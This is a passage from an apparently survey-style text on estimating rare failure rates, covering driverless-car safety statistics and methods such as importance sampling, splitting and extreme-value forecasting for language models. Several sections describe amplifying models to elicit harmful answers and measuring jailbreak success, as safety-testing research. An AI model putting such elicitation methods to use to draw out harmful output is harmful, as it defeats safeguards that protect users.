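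Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with a prior. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. They suggest that starting at 90% could be reasonable for a car with a simple back-up system that brings it to a safe stop and contains no machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional means.

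Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has now driven almost exactly the distance in the RAND study. Its safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Waymo crash counts in the table are calculated from its published percentages, and the upper limits are calculated from those counts.

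| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| A serious injury or a death | 3 | 0.029 | 0.21 |

For crashes with injuries, this is strong evidence. Even the upper limit is a fifth of the human rate, and for serious injuries and deaths together it is about a seventh. The comparison has weaknesses, but they would have to be very large to close gaps of that size. Waymo selects and analyses the data itself, although the crash reports also go to the federal road safety regulator, and Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed. Waymo leaves a crash out of the bottom row if it can't get the police report in time, so the count of three may be too low. But the human figure in that row includes only crashes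 reported to the police, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The record says much less about deaths. The bottom row puts them together with serious injuries, so anywhere from none to all three of those crashes may have been fatal. If none was, the upper limit on fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is the human figure in the RAND study almost to the decimal. One fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.7, and three would raise it to 2.9. Waymo may well be far safer than human drivers in this respect too, but its mileage alone can't yet establish that it is safer at all. (The comparison is also a rough one, since the RAND figure counts deaths rather than fatal crashes and includes motorways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or nothing.)

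Deaths may not have fallen by the same 95% as serious injuries, because different mistakes may cause them. The reductions already vary widely between types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. A rare fault that appears only at high speed could kill people without first causing any minor injuries.

A single death also greatly increases the mileage required under conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor who began with 90% confidence and needed 69 million clean miles would now need about 1.6 billion. This is because the worst prior after a death puts the safe cars at the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10^−15 per mile to allow for things like a burst tyre. Such cars would almost never kill anyone, so a death is nearly proof that this car is not one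 of them. This floor made no difference to the requirement before the death, but now an assessor who could defend a floor of 10^−11 would need only 710 million miles.

### Staged release

Companies start carrying passengers before they have driven 275 million miles. They start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon run cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa without a human specialist, at first only for its own employees. It had taken riders from a waiting list in Houston and Dallas since February, and it opened the service there to everyone in August.

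Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast such an expansion can safely go. Their assessor begins with a confidence P that the system has no dangerous design fault, in which case it will never cause an accident through its own design. About the remaining 1 − P the assessor assumes the worst. After T uses without an accident, the chance of another kT uses without one is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates q, of:

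[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^((k + 1)T)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who had no view about the failure rate, could expect only a 50% chance that a clean period would be followed by another of the same length. With P = 0.82, that chance rises to 95%. With P = 0.92, a clean period supports 95% confidence in a further period five times as long. Beyond that, the record adds little. For a further period a hundred times as long, 95% confidence requires P = 0.95, so the assessor must have had that confidence from the outset.

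Suppose a company is 80% confident in its car and will accept a 10% risk of an accident during testing. Each accident-free period then justifies another three times as long. The company can run one car for a month, three cars in the second month and nine in the third. If there are no accidents, those 13 car-months justify 39 more, so the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. With a fixed fleet and P = 0.92, one clean year supports the next five. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, one clean year supports only about the next year and a half, because a larger fleet drives the same distance in less time. Five clean years at that steady rate would support the next 7.2 years, but doubling production at that point would cut this to 5.8.

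The scheme is limited because engineers cannot claim much confidence that a car driving itself through city traffic has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues therefore substitute a very low accident rate, such as one in 100 million kilometres, and treat it as zero while the fleet is small. A car that met this rate would have a 1% chance of an accident over a million kilometres of testing, which is small compared with an accepted risk of 10%. But a fleet that drove 100 million kilometres a month would average one accident a month, even if every car met the target. Staged release can limit the risk of the first steps, but accidents will happen at full scale, and the company will again have to bound their rate.

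### What survives an update

Driving this many miles takes years, and the software changes during that time. Waymo's total rose by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If the current version had driven all of those miles without a death, and earlier miles didn't count, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in the RAND study.

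An update usually changes only part of the system, so discarding the earlier 220 million miles would be excessive. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a second confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the miles the new version would need if the old one had never driven and the assessor had only the two stated confidences.

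| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Clean miles the new version needs | Clean miles needed without the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 69 million |
| 99% | 19 million | 79 million |
| 80% | 170 million | 194 million |

A 1% doubt that the new version is as safe as the old one adds 19 million miles to the driving required. With a 20% doubt, the new version needs far more driving than the old one did, and the old version's record reduces that driving by only about an eighth. The assessor was 90% confident in the old version and is 80% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the 10% and 20% doubts don't overlap and add up to 30%, which leaves the assessor 70% confident in the new version before it has driven at all.

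More driving by the old version can weaken the case for the new one. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was close to perfect, and under the worst-case prior, that is when the new version is worse. A company with good regression tests could probably rule out such a pessimistic prior, but it would have to state that evidence and defend it.

The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city, with φ as the confidence that the new streets are no more dangerous. That confidence should often be modest. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers in San Francisco have about four times as many crashes with serious injuries or deaths per mile as drivers in Phoenix.

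A fatal crash may make a redesign unavoidable, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this could make the data on deaths obsolete. They also warn against using how often per mile a human safety driver takes over as a substitute, although companies have plenty of data on it. As a car improves, its safety driver is likely to trust it more and watch the road less, so takeovers can become rarer without the car becoming safer.

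### Gaps in the operating record

A record of use can contain every failure and still lack important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) considers a monitor inside a driverless car that approves or blocks each planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by approving a dangerous one. The log might show that it failed but not in which way.

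Knowing the type of error changes how many correct decisions an assessor needs only after a failure occurs. In one example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who doesn't know the type of error, and treats all errors alike, regains 95% confidence after roughly 10 billion more correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type needs about 10 trillion, even with evidence that neither type of error can be rarer than 10^−15. Without that evidence, no number of correct decisions is enough.

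The reason is similar to that for the death on the road. A monitor might be good because it blocks too much and almost never approves anything dangerous. If the one error was a dangerous approval, this monitor is not that kind, and its otherwise clean record looks more like luck. An assessor who lumps the errors together does not consider this, and so gets a more favourable answer from a calculation that both assessors would call conservative. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every way of dividing the errors between the two types and reporting the lowest.

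Analysts can find it hard to tell whether the monitor erred. When it blocks a manoeuvre, they have to simulate what the manoeuvre would have led to, so their count of false alarms depends partly on the simulator. Salako and Muhammad's model leaves out this uncertainty.

The analysis includes doubt about whether successive decisions are independent. As with the correlated tests of the previous section, a long clean run may only mean that the car has had an easy stretch. As the clean record grows, an assessor with any such doubt becomes more confident in the monitor for a while, but then that confidence falls, eventually to zero. The results also hold only between significant updates, so a frequently updated car would need either a new log after each significant update or a calculation like the one with φ.

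### Where θ comes from

An obvious objection is that nobody has verified θ. The trial is meant to replace opinion with evidence, yet in the table of X-ray trials, whether a company has to test 8,300 cases or 57,000 depends on an opinion. A company that wants to release its product has a strong motive to be confident in it. Engineers without that motive have also been badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

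The same three researchers answer the objection in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024). Anyone who approves a system on the strength of its design has some confidence that the safety argument is right, they argue, and leaving it unstated only hides how much depends on it. Suppose engineers claim that a system fails once in a billion uses. An assessor is 99% sure that they are right, and sure that if they are wrong the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The risk on the next use is then bounded by:

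0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−5

That is ten thousand times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Proving an even lower rate, with the same doubt about the proof, would not reduce it. Accident-free use reduces it slowly. With 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000, the bound on the chance of an accident on the next use falls to 1 in 10,000 only after 1,000 accident-free uses.

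Stating θ also allows others to check it. Strigini (2025) interprets it as a frequency, the share of newly certified airliner models that turn out to be as safe as their makers claimed. A regulator could review past safety claims to find how many proved false and by how much. Where there is no such history, Salako and Muhammad point to formal methods for questioning experts, which American nuclear regulators have used in risk assessments. Those methods make a judgement consistent and open to inspection but can't ensure that it is correct.

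The reply is convincing for aircraft, which have decades of certified designs to count. It is weaker for learned systems, because few have been in use for long, their developers replace them often, and hardly anyone publishes how earlier safety claims turned out. An assessor who can't defend a θ above one half gains nothing from the method. At one half, the driverless car needs 273 million clean miles, compared with 275 million in the RAND study, and the X-ray classifier needs 33,000 clean cases, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three.

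## Estimating a rare failure rate by making the failure common

A tester who can't defend a strong prior has only the trial's cases to go on, and estimating a rare failure rate by counting failures takes a great many cases. If a trial shows k failures, the observed rate typically misses the true rate by a fraction of about 1/√k (its relative standard error), so a precision of 10% takes about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that means ten million cases, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also calculates. Nearly all of those cases would be successes, which carry little information.

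Testers can estimate a rare failure rate with far fewer trials by changing the test so that failures become common, then calculating what the rate would have been without the change. In 2026 several research groups adapted this idea to language models.

### Importance sampling

The failure rate is the sum from the first section, here written μ = Σ p(x) · h(x), where p(x) is the probability of case x in use and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester draws cases from a different distribution q(x), called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

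μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the weight of case x. If the proposal makes a case 1,000 times more common than it is in use, a failure on it counts as one thousandth of a failure. With n cases drawn from the proposal, the estimate is:

μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · h(x_i)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals μ. This requires only that the proposal can produce every case on which the system fails in use.

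Suppose the invented X-ray classifier now misses some, but not all, of the collapsed lungs behind metal implants, and 1 in 10,000 images in use shows such a case. The company tests 1,000 images. It draws half of them from a collection of these implant cases and half from the ordinary hospital mix. An implant case is then about 5,000 times as common as in use and has a weight of 0.0002. Any other image is half as common as in use and has a weight of 2. If the classifier misses 200 implant cases and nothing else, the estimate is:

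μ̂ = (200 × 0.0002 + 0 × 2) / 1,000 = 0.00004

The estimated failure rate is 1 in 25,000, with a relative standard error of about 6%. Reaching the same precision by counting failures among ordinary patients would take about 6 million patients.

The saving depends on whether the company guessed correctly where the failures are. One miss among the ordinary images would have added 2/1,000 to the estimate, raising it about fiftyfold. The 6% does not reflect this risk, because the company calculated it from results with no such miss.

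The best possible proposal would draw only failures, each in proportion to its probability in use. Every case would then have the same weight, μ, so one case would be enough to determine μ. But the tester would need to know μ to build this proposal, so practical methods use an approximation of the proposal instead.

### Finding the inputs that cause failures

Kim and colleagues looked for a good proposal among the inputs. They took school arithmetic problems and replaced the names and numbers with variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They ran three fairly small language models on these versions and took each model's majority answer over several attempts. The failures were far from random. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, for example, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7.

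The researchers find such values automatically with the cross-entropy method, which begins by drawing all values with equal probability. After each round, the program raises the probability of the values that appear in the versions the model got wrong. After a few rounds, the proposal concentrates on the difficult values, and importance sampling corrects for this. Like the company in the X-ray example, the researchers keep some ordinary cases in the mix so that no weight can become very large.

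The method needs a list of possible inputs with known probabilities and a verified answer to each, but it doesn't need access to the model's internals. It matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer runs in the best case, which was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. On another problem, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it needed 3.7 times fewer runs with a majority vote over 4 answers and 16 times fewer with a vote over 16. The reduction grew because voting removes random errors and leaves systematic ones.

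"Five-nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Kim and colleagues obtained precise estimates only for higher rates, between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and left out combinations of model and problem that showed too few failures. They also reported only test sizes whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. They could check this because they had already run every version of each problem, but anyone who could do that would not need the method.

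### Sampling from an altered model

A language model has a failure rate even on a single fixed question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a given query produces a specified behaviour. They first asked five models the same 313 harmful questions repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once, always choosing the most probable next word. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

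Their proposal is an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Weighting its answers is difficult because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens:

w = Π p(token)/q(token)

If each ratio in a 200-token answer is 5% above 1, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000, so a few answers can determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this instability by blending the altered copy's token probabilities with the original model's, or by switching to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes all later ratios exactly 1. They choose the strength of the alteration and the blend with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the questions.

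In tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

The accuracy claim is hard to check at the lowest rates, because the direct estimates came from 10,000 samples per question. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded questions with no harmful answers from the comparison. For one offensive question, they estimate the elicitation probability of Microsoft's Phi-4 model at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to verify by counting. A mild rewording of the question raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. Because wording matters so much, they use estimates for many wordings to forecast the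 worst case among unseen ones. The next section covers this approach.

Dorman and colleagues alter the probabilities of complete texts instead. They multiply the probability of each text by e^(−λφ), where φ is a score such as reading difficulty and λ sets how strongly the sampling favours unusual scores. To draw from this distribution, a program repeatedly cuts a text at a random point, uses the model to generate a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a fixed rule. The researchers combined samples from several values of λ to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Successive texts share openings, so they are not independent, and the error ranges are approximate.

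### Extending a line

Developers usually have an earlier version of a model that fails more often, because they made the failure rare by further training, or fine-tuning. Reichherzer and colleagues use the difference between the two versions. In their running example, the open model Qwen3-8B has to write one line of code that compares two secret tokens, which are like passwords. An ordinary comparison can stop at the first character that differs, so the time it takes can reveal how much of a guess was right. A secure comparison takes the same time regardless. The researchers fine-tuned the model to write the secure comparison, and they count the ordinary one as a failure. Two thousand rollouts of either model version usually contain no failure, and the researchers needed a few hundred thousand to measure both rates directly.

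Let M be the model before fine-tuning and N the model after it. For each possible next token u, the researchers define a family of blended models:

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α · [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model N, 0 gives M, and positive values go past M in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning. Suppose an answer is a single token, and the failing token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in N and 1 in 1,000 in M. Each step of 1 in α then multiplies the odds of failure by ten:

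| α | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| −1 (fine-tuned model) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0 (earlier model) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 2 |

On a logarithmic scale, the probabilities lie almost on a straight line until they approach 1. A tester could measure the rate where it is high and extend the line down to α = −1. This is logit-path extrapolation, an earlier method that Reichherzer and colleagues build on. For the comparison of secret tokens, they measured the rate at four values of α with a total of 4,096 rollouts, about 87 times fewer than direct measurement took. The extended line came within a factor of about 2.5 of both direct counts. They concede that the close match was partly luck. For answers longer than one token, the mathematics doesn't guarantee a straight line, and theirs began to bend at values of α just above the ones they chose.

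Their own method, ALE (for "amplify, locate, estimate"), needs labelled rollouts at only one value of α. To choose it, the program measures how far the blended model's output has moved from M's at many values of α. This takes extra rollouts, but nobody has to check them for failures. It picks a value just before the failure rate starts to level off. The slope of the line then comes from the failures themselves. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers y, and differentiating its logarithm gives:

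d log P / dα = average, over the sampled failures, of d log p_α(y) / dα

The program has already calculated each answer's token probabilities, so estimating the slope requires no further sampling. In the running example, a batch of 1,024 rollouts at α = 4.5 contained 124 failures, a rate of 12%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away, so if the slope is s, its estimated failure rate is 0.12 · e^(−5.5s). If the slope were 1.5, the estimate would be about 1 in 32,000, and a 10% error in the slope would change it by a factor of 2.3.

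The researchers tested ALE on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, for which they also had direct counts. They used 1,024 labelled rollouts for each model pair and prompt. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the typical error was a factor of 1.4. On 32 rates, ALE had a typical error of a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.1 for a line through four points using the same number of labels. The unlabelled scan added about 1,700 to 2,900 rollouts per case, so ALE reduces labelling more than it reduces computation.

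An error of a factor of three is small enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, which 1,024 rollouts without a failure can't do. But all the evidence comes from one model writing short pieces of code, and the 41 rates include only those with at least five failures in the direct count. ALE also requires the full token probabilities of both versions, and fine-tuning that changed how often the failure occurs.

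### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Splitting, also called subset simulation, leaves the system's behaviour unaltered and breaks the path to failure into stages. A collision between two cars, for instance, can happen only after the gap between them has fallen below 20 metres, then 10, then 5 and so on. If A₁, A₂, …, A_k are such stages, each contained in the one before, and A_k is the failure, then:

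P(failure) = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · … · P(A_k | A_(k−1))

Suppose a system must pass through five stages to fail, and it has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each stage from the one before. The failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. To estimate it, the tester runs 1,000 simulations and keeps the hundred or so that reach the first stage. The tester then continues copies of these with fresh random events, keeps the ones that reach the second stage, and repeats this through the fifth. Multiplying the fractions that reach each stage gives the estimated failure rate. With 1,000 independent runs at each stage, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 21%. Counting failures in ordinary simulations would take 2.2 million runs to match that precision. In practice the copies resemble one another, so the error is larger.

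The tester needs a measure of how close a run is to failure. Distance works for cars, but a wrong answer has no obvious equivalent. A poor measure can also mislead the tester. If most close approaches come from dense traffic and most collisions from a sudden sensor fault, the runs that survive the early stages may include no sensor faults.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the measure from a neural network's internal representations. On a standard set of handwritten digits, where direct sampling provided the true error rate, its estimates were 400 to 500 times closer to that rate than those of conventional subset simulation. The paper also applies the method to attempts to get around a language model's safety rules, and reports an average error of 2.6%. The reference rates for that test had an average uncertainty of about 28% either way, so they can't confirm accuracy anywhere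 near 2.6%.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split answers while the model is writing them. The program starts N answers, each with a weight of 1/N. Every few tokens, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they look to end in failure. It then copies or drops answers until every group has the same number, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, two unfinished answers with a weight of 0.001 each might become eight with a weight of 0.00025 each. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that failed. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups, although poorly chosen groups make it less precise.

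Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model that, after a certain opening, turned toxic about once in 80,000 stories. With 14,336 stories per run, the best grouping was as precise as direct sampling with 2.16 times as many stories. Grouping stories only by how toxic they already were was less efficient than direct sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show where it is heading. The better groupings used the model's internal representations. Even with the best grouping, single runs varied by about 1.6 times the rate, so a single run gives an unreliable estimate. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average over 40 runs was within 4% of the reference rate. The reference rate comes from 13 toxic stories in about a million and has a standard error of 28%, so the close agreement is partly chance.

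In the same experiment, estimates from the method of Angell and colleagues varied more between runs than direct sampling would have with the same number of stories, so the method saved nothing. This was only one prompt, tested by a rival group, but it shows how much the savings depend on the case. Splitting also has an advantage if the definition of failure changes. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic, which made toxic stories more than six times as common. They could reuse the stories they already had, and the estimates from their best groupings stayed within about 2% of the reference rate. The importance-sampling estimates were about 60% too low because their proposals had concentrated on stories that met the old definition.

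### Failures that the altered process leaves out

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Reichherzer and colleagues found this when they asked for whole functions, which can be insecure in more than one way. In one case, the amplified batch contained none of the failing programs that the fine-tuned model wrote. The importance-sampling estimate from that batch was 77 times too low. The researchers calculated a 95% interval by resampling the same batch, and even its upper end was only a fiftieth of the true rate. The estimate is unbiased in theory because the amplified model could have written those programs. In a batch of 1,024 it almost never does, and when it does, the estimate is far too high.

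More amplification makes failures more frequent but can worsen this problem. When the researchers moved the proposal three steps further, the typical error of importance sampling hardly changed, but one estimated rate was 283 times too low. At a milder setting, a single failing answer had supplied 99% of the estimate for that rate, and the new batch didn't contain that answer.

ALE's line was off by only 31% in the case where importance sampling was 77 times too low, because a straight line can roughly predict the rate of failures that nobody sampled. But it was five times too high for an earlier version of the model on the same function, and eight times too low on another function. The researchers could explain many of these errors by comparing the amplified failures with those in the direct counts. A tester who relies on the method has no direct counts, and so can't tell whether the line's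 estimate is close or far off.

Wrong labels distort a weighted test more than an ordinary one. If a radiologist wrongly marks one ordinary image in the X-ray test as a miss, it adds as much to the estimate as 10,000 real misses of implant cases, because an ordinary image has a weight of 2 and an implant image has a weight of 0.0002. Automatic judges make such mistakes too. One of the coding tasks in Reichherzer and colleagues' test was to convert a data file safely, and an automatic check ran the program on a malicious file. In the direct counts for two versions of the model, all 13 failures were programs that read the file safely but didn't catch the resulting error. They failed the check without having done anything demonstrably unsafe, so even a precise estimate of that failure rate would not measure how often the model writes unsafe programs.

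### From an estimate to an upper limit

The methods for language models described so far mostly produce estimates, with error ranges that come from repeated runs or from approximations for large samples. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that holds for any number of tests. They work on machines that move, such as cars and drones, and test them in simulation. They draw a share α of the tests (not the α of the previous method) from conditions where they expect failures and the rest from normal operation. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if the shares are equal. With N independent tests, the failure rate is below the following limit with confidence 1 − β:

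μ̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here μ̂ is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. If no test fails, the first two terms are zero. At 95% confidence and W = 2, the third term is about 17/N, nearly six times the limit of 3/n from the same number of ordinary tests with no failures.

The X-ray test had this design, so the formula applies to it. The table compares the resulting upper limit with the Clopper–Pearson limit from ordinary patients, assuming the true rate is 4 in 100,000 and each test turns out as expected.

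| Images tested | Upper limit from ordinary patients, per 100,000 | Upper limit from the weighted test, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,730 |
| 1 million | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 million | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 million | 4.11 | 4.02 |

With 1,000 images, the weighted test estimates the failure rate far better than ordinary testing does, but its upper limit is far looser. The limit must allow for unsuspected failures outside the implant cases, and only about 500 of the images test for those. If the classifier missed 1 in 200 of all other images, a sample of 500 would still have about an 8% chance of containing no misses. No formula can remove that doubt without a further assumption, such as an engineering argument that failures can occur only in the cases the tester targeted.

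With very large samples, the weighted test is better because its limit approaches the true rate faster. Dietrich and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated car braking behind another. They took a set of speeds and distances that a simple model classified as safe and simulated the same situations with weaker brakes. They then used a learned model to find the region where collisions occurred, so they could test it more heavily. Running ten times as many tests brought the weighted limit about ten times closer to the true rate, but the ordinary limit only about three times closer. The method is most useful for simulations like these, because a computer can run millions of them.

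DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, took part in the research. It explains in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the limit holds only if the simulator resembles the real machine closely enough and the assumed mix of operating conditions is right. In the braking test, the researchers made every combination of speed and distance in the set equally likely. These combinations are not equally likely in real traffic, so the limit does not apply to collisions per journey.

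Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound for splitting that holds with high probability even if the tester looks at the results and stops early. For importance sampling on language models, blending in the original model token by token does not usefully limit the weights. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, each token's ratio can be as high as 2, so the weight of a 100-token answer can reach 2^100.

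A tester could instead draw half of the complete answers from the original model, which would keep every weight below 2 and make Dietrich and colleagues' formula valid. But with 1,024 rollouts, the size of ALE's labelled batch, the upper limit could not be lower than 1.7%. If the same number of ordinary rollouts produced no failures, the upper limit would be 0.3%.

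## Extrapolating to failures that no test produced

Importance sampling and splitting work only if the tester can produce failures. For some kinds of failure, nobody can find an input that causes one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) add in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. In either case, the tester has to estimate the failure rate from runs that succeeded. Researchers have tried measuring how close those runs came to failure, counting how often a test turns up something new, and examining a network's internal calculations.

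### Forecasting from near misses

A language model that refuses a harmful request in a test might still comply about once in 1,000 tries. That rate is the request's elicitation probability. A test that samples one answer per request would probably record a refusal both for this request and for one with an elicitation probability of 1 in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use these probabilities to predict how dangerous the worst query will be among far more queries than they tested.

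They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 100 has −1.53, and 1 in 2 has 0.37. The score has no maximum, so a line can extend upwards indefinitely without ever implying a probability above 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

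log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose a tester measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries. The fitted line shows that 1 query in 100 has a probability above 1 in 10,000, and 1 query in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. These probabilities correspond to scores of −2.22 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.29 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Two more steps of that size give the forecast for 100,000 queries:

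| Number of queries, n | Score that one query in n exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.65 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 1 in 49 |

The tester would learn that some user will probably find a query that produces a failure about once in 49 tries, even though a test with one answer per query would almost certainly have shown no failures.

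The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of values approximately follows one of three patterns. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, is straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern because the errors of language models fall in a similarly regular way as training grows. This analogy doesn't prove that the Gumbel pattern applies, and the other two patterns would bend the line.

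Even a perfectly accurate line would not give an upper limit. If 1 query in 100,000 exceeds a score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100,000 queries will exceed it. To be 95% sure that none does, the tester has to read the line at about 2 million queries. In this example, that raises the elicitation probability from 1 in 49 to 1 in 15, which still does not account for the uncertainty in a line fitted to ten points.

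### How well the forecasts did

For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that seldom refuses requests. They calculated how likely each query was to make a model write one particular sentence of harmful instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

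Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Jones and colleagues compared this with a log-normal fit, which uses a bell curve through all the scores instead of a line through the top ten, and found that its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Ordinary queries are evidently of little use for predicting the worst ones.

Some of the line's forecasts were far off. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

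Forecasts were much closer in a smaller test that sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers repeatedly and checked them for a telltale keyword, with an average error of a factor of 1.5. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query is asked once, which is 1 − Π(1 − p). This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to elicit one. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries had an average error of a factor of about 20.

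All of these models date from 2024 and are several generations old. The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues could check them because they had also run the larger set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice as far as anything they checked, although they suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. They assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same mix.

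### The missing group

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically why these forecasts miss. They split the error into parts:

forecast − actual highest score = T + C − G + a remainder

T is random error from fitting the line, and with ten points it is positive on average. To draw the line, the tester assigns a rarity to each of the ten highest scores. The standard rule treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that 1 query in 1,001 would exceed. On the plot's logarithmic scale, its average rarity is about 1 in 1,780, while for the tenth-highest score the rule is off by only about 5%. The scores therefore seem to climb faster with rarity than they do, and the extended line is too high on average.

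C is the effect of any bend in the true curve. The forecast is too high if scores grow more slowly than the line as rarity increases, and too low if they grow faster.

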